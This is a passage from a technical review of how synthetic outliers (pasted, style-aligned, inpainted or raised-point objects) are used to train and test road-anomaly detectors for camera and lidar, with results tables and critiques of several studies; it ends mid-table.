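Bevandić and colleagues ran both of these tests in 2018 to compare two outlier detectors trained on Vistas street scenes and ImageNet pictures. One was trained only on whole images of each kind, and the other was also trained on street scenes with ImageNet objects pasted in. AP here measures how well each detector finds the inserted object, so it should be low when the object is a known one.

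| Object to find | AP, whole images only | AP, with pasted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted animal, resized to at least 10% of the scene | 13.14% | 87.87% |
| Pasted animal, original size, at least 1% | 2.39% | 78.58% |
| Known object moved within one Vistas scene | 3.56% | 19.74% |
| Known object moved between Cityscapes scenes | 2.39% | 7.62% |
| Known object moved from Vistas to Cityscapes | 9.14% | 34.12% |
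| Real animal in a Vistas scene | 2.40% | 25.61% |

The detector trained on pasted objects also reacts to pasted cars and people, and Bevandić and colleagues conclude that part of its success comes from recognising the pasting. An object moved within one scene was photographed by the same camera and in the same weather as its surroundings, so the detector can recognise the pasting only from the object's edges and new position. An object moved from Vistas to Cityscapes also has image texture from a different camera, and the detector finds it more easily.

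The detector can't be relying only on signs of pasting, because it finds pasted animals far more reliably than pasted known objects. It also improves on real animals, which aren't pasted. But its AP on real animals is less than a third of its AP on pasted ones, and that figure comes from only eight images.

SLEEG's gain from irregular polygons and PEBAL's from a single pasted class likewise suggest that networks learn some of each.

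Even detectors that never trained on pasted objects can react to poor compositing. Between the March and June 2019 editions of Fishyscapes Web, Blum and colleagues improved how they overlaid objects, adding motion and depth blur and a glow that imitates overexposure. The AP of their best density-based detector, which flags image features that are rare in Cityscapes, fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The objects also changed, but they were probably no harder to detect in general, since the AP of scoring by the largest softmax probability barely changed (17.7% and 17.8%).

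Researchers who train detectors for particular household objects met the same problem earlier. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that the edges of pasted objects, though barely visible to people, made detectors perform badly. The remedy was several copies of each scene, with the same objects in the same places but different blending at the edges, so that the type of edge carried no information about the object. This raised AP by 8 points over training without blending. In *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023), plain pasting again gave the worst results, and a mixture of four blending methods gave the best.

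Researchers can also vary the blending to test whether artefacts explain a result. *ContextShift* (2026), which measures how much object detectors depend on an object's surroundings, repeated its experiment with five levels of blending, from raw pasting to heavy colour matching. The size of the effect changed but its pattern did not, so the blending was not causing the pattern.

### Aligning the style of the pasted object

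The most limited remedy changes only how the cut-out looks. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023) starts with COCO objects and Cityscapes scenes, as AnomalyMix does, and adds ISSA, an image generator trained on Cityscapes. ISSA's encoder separates an image's content from its style, so its generator can redraw one image's content in another's style.

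Zhang and colleagues choose COCO objects that nothing else covers, redraw them in the style of a Cityscapes scene and paste them at random positions. Each object keeps its shape, so its COCO outline can still be used as the mask. They then fine-tune only the last layer of DeepLabv3+, with a loss that lowers the five highest known-class logits at each outlier pixel.

They repeated the training with unaltered COCO objects and tested both versions on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images:

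| Anomaly score | AP, plain pasting | AP, style aligned | FPR95, plain pasting | FPR95, style aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, negated | 32.32% | 51.16% | 20.76% | 18.02% |
| Largest logit, negated | 51.79% | 67.35% | 12.61% | 9.36% |
| Free energy | 52.32% | 69.93% | 11.92% | 8.38% |
| Gap between largest and smallest logit, negated | 45.02% | 66.32% | 9.14% | 5.74% |

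Style alignment raises AP by 16 to 21 points, even though the objects still have hard edges and random positions. This is strong evidence that foreign colour and texture had been an easy cue. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, and the choice of loss can matter about as much. With the largest logit as the score, AP is 67.35% when the loss penalises the top five logits and 52.24% when it penalises all of them. PEBAL has an AP of 59.83% with the same network, which their method beats with style alignment but not with plain pasting.

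The advantage nearly disappears on Road Anomaly, where their best AP is 46.39%, against PEBAL's 45.10%. They attribute the low scores to domain shift. Blending pasted objects into Cityscapes images does not prepare the network for streets that look different, and they show false alarms on unfamiliar fences and on the small stones of an unpaved road.

### Size set by distance

A cut-out with perfect colours can still be the wrong size. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, calculate how large an object should appear at each point on the road. They assume that the road is flat and that the camera's focal length $f$ (in pixels), its height $H$ above the road and its downward tilt $\theta$ are known. At a height $v$ in the image, measured from the centre and negative below it, an object one metre wide should cover

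$$P = \frac{\cos\theta}{H}\,(f\tan\theta - v)$$

pixels. The horizon lies at $f\tan\theta$, so the bracket is simply the distance below the horizon in pixels. With a level camera 1.5 metres above the road, $P$ is 200 at a point 300 pixels below the horizon and 40 at a point 60 pixels below it. A crate half a metre wide should therefore be 100 pixels wide at the nearer point and 20 at the farther one. With the focal length of the Cityscapes camera, about 2,265 pixels, those points are roughly 11 and 57 metres away.

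Lis and colleagues lay a grid on the road, with points 3.5 metres apart along it and 1 metre apart across it. They shift each point at random and paste objects at some of them. Each object must represent a physical size of 0.25 to 0.55 metres, which is 50 to 110 pixels at the nearer point in the example. They pick cut-outs that are already the right size in pixels, because resizing would leave traces of its own.

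The cut-outs are cars, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights from Cityscapes itself, so they come from the same camera as the background. The dataset's labels supply the masks. A distant car 60 pixels across may stand in for a 30-centimetre object near the camera. Using known classes as obstacles is harmless here because the network only separates obstacles from road and doesn't name them.

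Their network can also receive $P$ as an extra input, so they tested the two changes separately. For comparison, they pasted objects of any size, spread evenly over the road's area in the image.

| $P$ given to network? | Pasted sizes | RoadObstacle21 mean F1 | AP | Lost and Found NoKnown mean F1 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Set by distance | 67.1 ± 1.7% | 75.2 ± 0.1% | 68.6 ± 0.4% | 87.4 ± 0.4% |
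| Yes | Any | 56.1 ± 1.7% | 77.1 ± 0.9% | 52.4 ± 2.6% | 82.1 ± 3.3% |
| No | Set by distance | 52.5 ± 6.7% | 70.6 ± 1.0% | 63.5 ± 3.9% | 86.0 ± 0.8% |
| No | Any | 43.7 ± 6.6% | 73.3 ± 1.7% | 48.5 ± 6.4% | 74.5 ± 10.2% |

Setting the size of inserted objects by distance raises mean F1 by 9 to 16 points, but lowers AP slightly on RoadObstacle21. Lis and colleagues observed that networks trained on objects of any size covered large obstacles more completely, which helps AP, but missed small ones and flagged harmless specks. A leaf near the car and a crate far away can cover the same number of pixels, so a network must learn how size varies with distance to ignore the leaf and flag the crate.

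The comparison doesn't isolate perspective, because the distance-based strategy also limits objects to a narrow range of physical sizes. Changing that range affects the results even when perspective is respected. On the validation images for RoadObstacle21, objects of 0.5 to 0.9 metres gave a mean F1 of 65.6%, while objects of 0.75 to 1.25 metres gave 49.5%. Some of the gain over "any size" may therefore come from training on objects about as large as those in the test.

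The geometry doesn't have to be exact. RoadObstacle21 comes without camera data, so Lis and colleagues guessed the camera height and placed the horizon 16 pixels above the top of the visible road.

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, also take their objects from Cityscapes, but for a different reason. They argue that COCO objects train networks to detect unusual texture, whereas a bin or traffic cone that is harmless on the pavement becomes a hazard in the lane. They move such background objects onto the road and discard implausible results by hand, which leaves over 6,000 images. Trained on these and conventional synthetic images, their detector reaches an AP of 94.13% on Road Anomaly but only 77.81% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. They attribute the lower score to the detector's reliance on layout, which helps little with tiny isolated obstacles. Moving objects within Cityscapes scenes may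 contribute little to the high score on Road Anomaly, because the detector also uses a large DINOv2 backbone, and UEM reached 92.86% on that dataset with DINOv2 and pasted COCO objects.

### Painting the object into the scene

A generative model can draw the object directly into the scene, so there is no cut-out to adjust. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a pipeline called POC. POC takes a street scene and two short texts, one naming a place and one naming an object. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can fill a marked region to match a text, and Grounded-SAM, which outlines whatever a text names.

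For a sheep on the road, the pipeline works like this:

1. Grounded-SAM outlines "the road", and POC picks a region of random size and position inside it.
2. Stable Diffusion receives a square crop around the region and the text "A good photo of a sheep", and redraws the region.
3. Grounded-SAM looks for a sheep in the redrawn region. Its outline becomes the mask, and if it finds no sheep, POC discards the image.
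4. POC blurs the mask and uses it to blend the new object into the original photograph.

The last step uses the same equation as plain pasting, but the blurred mask has values between 0 and 1 near the edge. This softens the object's outline and keeps some of the shadow or reflection that the generator drew around it, while restoring lane markings that the generator altered elsewhere. The generator also adapts the object to the scene's lighting, most visibly at night, and tends to make a bird smaller than a bin in the same region.

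de Jorge and colleagues asked people to choose the more realistic of two images, one with the object placed on the road and the other with it placed at random. They preferred the road placement in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, and had no clear preference in the rest. The difference is modest because road fills so much of a Cityscapes image that a random position often lands on it.

For their main experiment, they retrained three detectors with pasted COCO objects, with painted objects of the same COCO classes, and with 25 other classes that might turn up on a street, such as dumped mattresses and wheelie bins. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the results were:

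| Detector | Measure | Pasted COCO objects | Painted, same classes | Painted, 25 street classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | AP | 64.5% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| | FPR95 | 13.1% | 9.2% | 11.4% |
| RPL | AP | 58.4% | 69.2% | 74.2% |
| | FPR95 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| RbA | AP | 70.9% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| | FPR95 | 8.7% | 3.3% | 5.4% |

With the same object classes, painting objects into the scene instead of pasting them raises AP by 8 to 11 points. This is the clearest evidence that a better fit with the scene helps detect real obstacles. But the better fit combines several changes, since painted objects also stand on the road and differ in size from pasted ones.

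The results on RoadAnomaly21 are less favourable. RPL's AP falls from 78.3% with pasted objects to 68.0% with painted ones of the same classes, and its FPR95 rises from 18.1% to 46.8%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the strong domain shift in that set limits the benefit of realism. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the older Road Anomaly set also consists of varied web photographs, and the same change raises RPL's AP there from 59.2% to 64.2%. Switching to the 25 street classes also brings AP on RoadAnomaly21 back to 78.2%, though FPR95 is still 26.9%.

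Generated objects may have telltale flaws of their own, so painting them in could replace one shortcut with another. To guard against this, De Jorge and colleagues also painted cars, people and other known objects, which count as normal, into the test sets they made with POC. A detector that flagged everything synthetic would flag these too and lose precision. If POC drew evenly from all 31 object types, 25 unfamiliar and 6 known, and the objects were of similar size, that detector's precision could reach only about 81%. Mask2Anomaly, trained on the 25 street classes, has an AP of 95.8% on the Cityscapes version, so it must distinguish most painted outliers from painted known objects.

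Inpainting has practical limits too. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) reports that generators handle small objects poorly, and that enlarging the surrounding crop before inpainting helps. It also finds that stronger generators, such as Flux and Qwen Image, tend to be worse at producing objects that don't belong in a scene. Outlier training needs such objects, so a newer generator won't necessarily produce better training data. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* uses a similar pipeline for detectors that draw bounding boxes.

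### ClimaOoD: generating weather, position and object

POC changes one region of a real photograph, while *ClimaOoD*, from December 2025, generates the street as well as the object. It takes as input an object's name, plus label maps and descriptions from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos.

Stable Diffusion draws a new street from a text prompt such as "tunnel, rainy, daytime", while an added network called ControlNet keeps roads and buildings where the label map puts them. A placement module then chooses a box for the object. It learns to predict boxes like the 64 sampled from each scene's drivable area, where boxes closer to the camera are meant to be larger. An inpainting model uses the scene description to draw an object, such as a horse or a sofa, in the chosen box. Grounded-SAM outlines the object to produce a mask, and a further step smooths the mask.

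The printed rule sets box height to image height divided by vertical position, which gives larger boxes near the camera only if position is measured from the bottom edge. Even then, the box sizes are plausible but not physically exact, because in the camera geometry that Lis and colleagues derived, apparent size grows in proportion to distance below the horizon.

The training set has 10,230 images with 93 types of object, six kinds of scene (city street, highway, tunnel, petrol station, residential area and car park) and six conditions (clear, rain, fog, snow, cloud and night). Four detectors trained on it gave these results, with the original training data before the arrow and the new data after it:

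| Detector | Measure | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Road Anomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | AP | 78.27 → 81.32% | 88.62 → 90.47% | 89.39 → 91.26% | 98.40 → 97.95% |
| | FPR95 | 3.97 → 3.52% | 6.07 → 5.21% | 8.42 → 7.35% | 0.04 → 0.03% |
| RPL | AP | 70.62 → 75.89% | 71.60 → 78.93% | 88.53 → 91.08% | 96.71 → 97.54% |
| | FPR95 | 2.52 → 2.78% | 17.75 → 14.32% | 7.22 → 5.98% | 0.09 → 0.12% |
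| Mask2Anomaly | AP | 69.46 → 74.15% | 80.05 → 83.67% | 95.49 → 94.96% | 92.83 → 95.26% |
| | FPR95 | 9.31 → 7.86% | 13.94 → 11.59% | 2.39 → 2.18% | 0.16 → 0.13% |
| UNO | AP | 74.49 → 80.12% | 87.21 → 89.76% | 90.28 → 92.04% | 80.09 → 84.37% |
| | FPR95 | 6.86 → 5.79% | 6.88 → 5.42% | 6.02 → 4.85% | 1.59 → 1.38% |

AP and FPR95 each improve in 14 of the 16 cases. Most of the gains are small, so this consistency matters more than any single figure. AP rises by 2.9 points on average (the text of *ClimaOoD* gives 3.25), with the largest gains on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. RbA's FPR95 on that dataset drops by less than half a point, which would reduce false alarm pixels from about 83,000 to about 74,000 on a fully scored two-megapixel frame.

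Some of the baselines are also weaker than published results. UNO's AP on RoadObstacle21 rises from 80.09% to 84.37% with the new data, but Shoeb and colleagues list UNO at 93.19% there without it. The models or test images may differ, but the new data doesn't necessarily improve on the best available version of each detector.

A further comparison tries to separate realistic objects from varied streets. It uses three training sets described as equal in size: the original data, clear city streets from the new dataset, and the full range of scenes and weather. On RoadAnomaly21, the results were:

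| Training data | RbA AP | RbA FPR95 | RPL AP | RPL FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.39% | 8.42% | 88.53% | 7.22% |
| Generated, clear city streets | 90.15% | 7.96% | 89.77% | 6.85% |
| Generated, all scenes and weather | 91.26% | 7.35% | 91.08% | 5.98% |

Slightly more than half of the gain in AP comes from the step that adds scenes and weather. On RoadObstacle21, RbA's AP falls with each step, from 98.40% to 98.27% and then to 97.95%.

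The comparison has two flaws. The "original" set is supposed to mix pasted objects with objects from earlier inpainting methods, so the comparison doesn't test against plain pasting. The scores for this set are also the same as the baseline scores in the main table, where RPL's figures for Road Anomaly and Fishyscapes are within 0.01 points of those its developers published for pasted COCO objects. It is therefore unclear whether anyone retrained the baseline on a set of equal size.

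The dataset also has a test for bad weather, with 1,200 images that its makers selected by hand. They ran the four detectors in their published form:

| Scene | RPL AP, clear → adverse | RPL FPR95 | UNO AP, clear → adverse | UNO FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 74.0 → 72.0% | 6.8 → 7.4% | 74.8 → 73.0% | 6.0 → 6.8% |
| Highway | 82.8 → 81.2% | 4.5 → 5.0% | 83.5 → 82.0% | 4.8 → 5.4% |
| Car park | 87.2 → 86.0% | 4.2 → 4.8% | 88.0 → 87.0% | 3.8 → 4.2% |
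| Tunnel | 69.5 → 68.0% | 9.8 → 10.5% | 70.5 → 69.0% | 10.4 → 11.2% |

Adverse weather never lowers any of the four detectors' AP by more than two points, or raises their FPR95 by more than two. The introduction to *ClimaOoD* describes a larger effect, with average FPR95 rising from 7.8% to 11.0%, but the detailed results average about 14.5% in clear weather and 15.4% in adverse weather. The kind of scene matters much more. In clear weather, RPL's AP is almost 18 points lower in tunnels than in car parks.

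These images are synthetic too, and the same generator produced the street, the weather and the object. Generated fog may leave out much of what makes real fog hard for detectors, such as drops on the lens or glare from headlights, so the small losses are weak evidence that they can cope with bad weather. The test images also come from the generated training set. This doesn't affect the results above, but a detector trained on all 10,230 images would be tested on pictures it had already seen.

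### Realism, variety or more streets

Realism is the best-supported explanation for the gains on test images that resemble Cityscapes. Style alignment and POC both improve AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found substantially without adding new street scenes. Object variety has a less consistent effect. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced the painted COCO classes with their 25 street classes, AP on those images fell by 4 points for Mask2Anomaly and 2 for RbA, but rose by 5 for RPL.

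More varied backgrounds probably matter at least as much when the test images come from elsewhere. De Jorge and colleagues painted the same list of objects into three sets of streets: Cityscapes, the Indian roads of IDD, and ACDC, which has real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Mask2Anomaly, trained on pasted COCO objects, had an AP of 93.9% on Cityscapes, 85.5% on IDD and 72.8% on ACDC. The outliers kept high anomaly scores on all three, but ordinary pixels scored higher in unfamiliar streets. Training Mask2Anomaly with painted objects instead of pasted ones barely changed its AP on ACDC, which stayed between 72.0% and 74.5%. The same change raised RPL's AP on ACDC from 65.4% to at least 81.2%, so better objects also reduce the loss of accuracy in unfamiliar streets for some detectors.

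None of these experiments shows how much the networks still rely on artefacts. Higher scores on real obstacles show that better-fitting objects make better training data, but a network could score higher and still react to the edges or texture of anything inserted. A direct check would be to repeat the 2018 test with each new method, inserting cars and pedestrians the same way as the outliers and counting how often the detector wrongly flags them.

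## Object detectors, lidar and mobile robots

All the detectors described so far score the pixels of a photograph. Many driving systems also use object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise, and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each requires a different method of inserting outliers.

### Boxes around unfamiliar objects

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so it always produces scores for a crate on the road. An object detector outputs boxes only where it finds something, so it can miss the crate and output nothing there. Ordinary training encourages such misses because the loss treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background. Outlier training has to teach the detector to draw boxes around objects it would otherwise miss, so every inserted object needs an accurate box label.

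*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, from March 2026, introduces a method called SynOE-OD, which makes its training images in four steps:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street. The list has 90 entries, mostly animals and household items.
2. The pipeline picks a known object, such as a car, or a free patch of road, and takes a square crop of 128, 256 or 512 pixels around it.
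3. Stable Diffusion paints a random object from the list into the crop, which then goes back into the photograph.
4. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text names, searches the crop for the new object and draws a tight box around it.

The last step also catches failures. Stable Diffusion sometimes paints another car when prompted to replace a car with a penguin. Grounding DINO therefore searches for both, and if it detects a car, the object keeps its old label. This happened with 1,307 of 9,952 painted-over cars. If Grounding DINO detects neither, the pipeline deletes the box.

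The detector starts from weights trained on large general datasets such as COCO, then continues training on the painted street scenes with one extra class for outliers. The researchers tried this with Grounding DINO itself and with DINO-DETR, a detector with a fixed list of classes. Most of the street scenes came from NuImages, a driving dataset, and some runs added Cityscapes and BDD100K.

AP has a different meaning for boxes. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box exceeds a threshold, and the score here is an average over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The main test was OoDIS, a benchmark that adds object-level labels to existing anomaly datasets:

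| Method | RoadObstacle AP | RoadAnomaly AP | Fishyscapes AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS, which builds objects from uncertain regions | 8.1% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Text-prompted detectors, no fine-tuning | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| SynOE-OD | 54.0% | 29.4% | 33.4% |

The last row probably combines two detectors, since its Fishyscapes score matches the one given elsewhere for Grounding DINO, while its other two scores match those of DINO-DETR. The researchers picked the training checkpoint with the highest outlier AP for each detector. If they measured that AP on the test sets, the scores are somewhat inflated.

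Further runs show where the ability to find outliers comes from:

| Detector | Fine-tuning | RoadObstacle AP | RoadAnomaly AP | Lost and Found AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | NuImages, no outliers | 13.0% | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| DINO-DETR | NuImages, painted outliers | 47.0% | 27.0% | 20.8% |
| DINO-DETR, not pretrained on COCO | NuImages, painted outliers | 40.0% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| DINO-DETR | NuImages and Cityscapes, painted outliers | 50.0% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
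| Grounding DINO | None | 48.3% | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Grounding DINO | NuImages, no outliers | 11.9% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Grounding DINO | All three datasets, painted outliers | 50.4% | 19.1% | 31.0% |

Grounding DINO was already good at finding unfamiliar objects, but ordinary fine-tuning on street scenes destroyed most of that ability. Fine-tuning with painted outliers kept its scores close to the original ones, so the outliers mainly preserved what this detector could already do. DINO-DETR gained far more from them, but it also relied on pretraining on COCO, which more than doubled its AP on RoadAnomaly. COCO has labelled boxes for elephants, sheep and other animals, so the detector had already been trained on some of the kinds of object in that test.

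Accurate boxes were essential. AP on RoadObstacle was 46.9% when the boxes were redrawn to fit the painted objects, but 1.3% when the painted objects kept the boxes of the objects they replaced. A penguin is much narrower than a car, so a detector that learns to draw car-sized boxes around penguins will fail the overlap test. Leaving some painted objects unlabelled did less harm, lowering DINO-DETR's AP on RoadAnomaly from 26.0% to 20.0%.

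Position mattered more than the choice of objects. In tests without COCO pretraining, painting over known objects gave an AP of 10.0% on Lost and Found, and painting on free road gave 16.6%. Adding the object types from Lost and Found to the generator's list left AP at 9.8%, even though these were the objects in the test. PEBAL similarly gained only a few points on real obstacles from a wider range of pasted classes.

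Outlier training also makes the detector slightly worse at finding known objects. In a revised version of the study, average AP on the known classes fell from 40.8% to 38.8%. AP fell by more than three points each for bicycles and trailers, and by less than one each for pedestrians and buses. The pipeline had painted over about a third of the labelled bicycles and trailers but none of the pedestrians or buses, so some of the loss probably comes from having fewer examples. Painting outliers only on free road would avoid covering labelled objects. As training continued over four epochs, Grounding DINO's AP on known classes rose from 43.2% to 47.7%, but its AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 29.8% to 25.8%.

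### Why an object in a lidar scan needs a shadow

A lidar sends out laser pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and records the distance to the surface each pulse hits. The result is a point cloud, a set of 3D positions, and a segmentation network labels every point.

If a crate is in the way, the pulse returns from the crate and the road behind it gets no point. Suppose the lidar is 1.8 metres above the road, and the far side of a crate half a metre high is 10 metres away. A pulse that just clears the crate reaches the road at

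$$10 \times \frac{1.8}{1.8 - 0.5} \approx 13.8 \text{ metres},$$

so nearly four metres of road behind the crate should be empty. If someone inserts a crate and leaves those road points in place, the crate is effectively transparent. A network could learn to detect transparency instead of crates, just as it can learn the hard edges of pasted cut-outs in photographs.

The crate should also have lidar points only on the side facing the sensor, and fewer of them the farther away it is. At 40 metres, about a sixteenth as many pulses hit it as at 10 metres.

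Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, meet these requirements by projecting the scan and a 3D model of the object into a range image, a grid with one cell for each direction the lidar measures. Where the object and the road fall into the same cell, the nearer point hides the other. Converting the grid back into points gives an object that casts a shadow and follows the lidar's sampling pattern.

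They also calculate how brightly each point reflects the laser:

$$i = \frac{\rho \max(0, -\langle n, r\rangle)}{d^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the material, $n$ the direction the surface faces, $r$ the direction of the pulse and $d$ the distance. A surface facing the lidar returns a quarter as much light at 20 metres as at 10.

Mosco and colleagues use these objects for testing and train their detector, LIDO, without outliers. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) places extra real objects into scans for ordinary training and similarly accounts for what they hide.

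### Resizing known objects

REAL, a method by Cen and co-authors (2022), makes stand-ins for unknown objects by randomly resizing objects of known classes already in the scan, rather than importing new ones. It uses these stand-ins to train several extra classifiers that predict the probability of an unknown class, as *PDF* (2024) explains. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) used three such classifiers when it tested REAL.

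Resizing keeps the objects in plausible places and needs no other dataset. But a car shrunk to half its size still has all its original points, packed too closely together, and a shadow that fits the full-sized car. The resized objects also keep the shapes of known classes, and an unknown object such as an armchair doesn't look much like a small car.

The available scores suggest that this limits the method. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on two miscellaneous classes from the SemanticKITTI dataset. REAL has an AP of 20.1%, compared with 36.1% for a method that uses the same kind of network but no stand-in objects, and 44.7% for LiON. LiON inserts varied shapes from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional models, and learns a penalty for abstaining at each point, much like PEBAL. However, the three methods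 differ in more than their outliers, and the two test classes contain little that resembles a road hazard.

### Spotting the Unexpected

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), provides a more realistic test. Their car carried eight cameras and a lidar with 128 beams, twice as many as in SemanticKITTI. They recorded 70 sequences with unfamiliar objects. Two show objects they came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, they placed objects that do not occur in the training data, such as chairs, ladders and surfboards, on quiet roads while two spotters watched for traffic. Nineteen sequences are for validation and 51 are for testing, with the test labels hidden.

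A scan contains around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen typically belong to an unfamiliar object. Anomalies make up 0.03% of all points and normal points 36.9%, with the rest unlabelled. Random scores would therefore give an AP of about 0.08%. The evaluation covers only points within 50 metres and objects with at least five points.

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several camera methods to Mask4Former-3D, a mask network for lidar, but all of them did badly. On the test set, AP was 0.95% with the largest logit and 0.81% with RbA's score. The best result, 5.17%, came from measuring the disagreement between three separately trained networks. The single networks often made confident mistakes, such as labelling a chair on the road as a vehicle.

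Distance makes the task much harder. For the three networks together, AP was 8.49% at 10 to 20 metres, 3.42% at 20 to 30 metres and 0.38% at 30 to 40 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in just over two seconds.

Camera detectors found more of the same objects. On the validation sequences, UNO and Mask2Anomaly, both trained with pasted outliers, had APs of 37.1% and 36.4%, and RbA reached 37.1% without outlier training. This test is easier than one on the full lidar scan because it covers only the points visible to the front camera. The camera detectors had FPR95s between 62% and 78%. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute some of these false alarms to different labelling rules, because Cityscapes leaves car parks and the backs of traffic signs unlabelled, while STU counts them as normal.

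### Raising patches of road

Li and colleagues argue that cut-and-paste suits lidar poorly because transplanted objects have the wrong point density and broken boundaries. Their alternative, Point Raise, makes obstacles out of the road by picking a random road point, collecting the points within a radius of 0.25 to 0.75 metres, pulling them towards the lidar and lifting each by 0.25 to 0.75 metres. At the recommended setting, a patch of road 10 to 11 metres away shrinks from one metre deep to about half a metre, so its shape is more like an object's.

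*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, changes the shape of the patches. Its procedure, Perlin Raise, covers a larger patch with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics to create natural textures. It selects the 30% of points with the highest noise values, lifts them by up to 0.4 metres in proportion to the noise, and labels the largest connected cluster as an outlier.

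They combined this with a module called NDP, which accounts for uneven class sizes. In SemanticKITTI, vegetation makes up more than a quarter of the points and people less than 1%, so a fixed anomaly score that suits the common classes can misjudge the rare ones. NDP compares each point's logits with patterns it has learned for the classes and rescales the anomaly score accordingly.

On the STU test set, the results are:

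| Method | Outliers in training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Unlabelled points | 3.92% | 78.60% |
| Three networks combined | None | 5.17% | 58.05% |
| Relative energy | Point Raise | 10.17% | 21.69% |
| LIDO | None | 14.99% | 34.29% |
| NDP | Perlin Raise and unlabelled points | 61.31% | 3.30% |

LIDO has a higher AP than the detector trained with Point Raise, so synthetic outliers don't guarantee a better result. NDP has a much higher AP than both, but the rescaling module explains only part of the difference. Without the module, NDP's AP on the validation sequences falls from 74.2% to 58.7%, still far above the relative-energy detector's 10.7%.

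That remaining gap cannot come from the scoring formula. The relative-energy detector gives each point extra logits for outliers and uses the score

$$\Delta E = \log \frac{\sum_{\text{outlier}} e^{z}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{z}}.$$

Without the module, the newer detector uses $\log(1 + e^{\Delta E})$. This rises whenever $\Delta E$ does, so for the same logits both formulas rank the points identically and give the same AP. The improvement must come from changes in training. The patches have different shapes, each outlier point counts 10,000 times as much as a normal one instead of 100 times, and unlabelled points have a separate loss. Removing that loss lowers AP on the validation sequences only from 74.2% to 67.1%, so it explains a small part of the improvement. No experiment separates the effects of the other two changes.

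Li and colleagues also compared different sources of outliers on the validation sequences:

| Outliers in training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled points | 2.09% | 22.51% |
| Unlabelled points and Perlin Raise, same loss | 11.03% | 8.28% |
| Perlin Raise | 67.10% | 1.92% |
| Perlin Raise, with a separate loss for unlabelled points | 74.24% | 1.43% |

Adding unlabelled points to the raised patches cut AP by 56 points when the same loss was used for both. The unlabelled regions mostly contain a few recurring types of object, such as bins, lamps and parking meters, and Li and colleagues think the network overfits to them. Chan and colleagues found that training on the void regions of Cityscapes did similar harm.

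The separate loss pushes unlabelled points towards an outlier probability of 0.9 instead of 1, to reflect doubt about what they are. A target of 1.0 still gives an AP of 73.1%, so the lower target probably isn't why the loss helps. A likelier reason is that the loss grows only in proportion to the error, whereas the usual logarithmic loss penalises confident mistakes very heavily.

Finding points is easier than outlining objects. On the test set, NDP recovers only 25.6% of the objects at an overlap above 50%, compared with 34.0% for the relative-energy detector, although it produces far fewer false objects. NDP hardly affects the known classes. Panoptic quality, a score that rewards accurate outlines and penalises missed and false objects, falls from 52.7% to 52.4% on ordinary STU scenes, whereas training an extra class on unlabelled points lowers it to 27.0%.

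Perlin Raise does not model occlusion, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The lifted points leave a hole in the road that does not match the shadow a real object would cast, and they no longer lie along the lidar's measuring directions. The detector still finds real chairs and buckets, so useful training evidently does not require an accurate shadow. An accurate shadow could still improve the results, but nobody has compared raised patches with and without one.

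### Robots away from the road

There is little evidence on training with inserted outliers for trains, warehouse vehicles and off-road robots. Raising patches of ground should be easiest to adapt to warehouses, where the floor is flat and objects on it stand out. On a forest track, ordinary rocks and ruts could look much like the raised patches, so the robot might learn to flag ground it has to drive over.

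## Results across test sets, places and weather

The outlier head that Bevandić and colleagues trained on pasted patches in 2019 detects pasted objects much better than real ones. In the leaderboard that Tian and colleagues reproduce, it has an AP of 96.76% on the hidden images of Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are pasted in. This is the highest score of any detector on that test set. Its AP falls to 31.31% on the hidden images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the objects are real.

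Part of the drop from Static to Lost and Found occurs because the real obstacles in Lost and Found cover much less of the image, so even random scores have a lower AP there. Blum and colleagues measured an AP of 2.5% for random scores on Static and 0.3% on Lost and Found. If a detector caught 95% of outlier pixels and wrongly flagged 0.29% of inlier pixels on both sets, its precision would be about 89% on Static and 50% on Lost and Found.

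FPR95 doesn't depend on how rare the outliers are, and for the outlier head it rises from 0.29% to 19.02%. Other detectors in the leaderboard give some idea of the cause:

| Detector | Outliers in training | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
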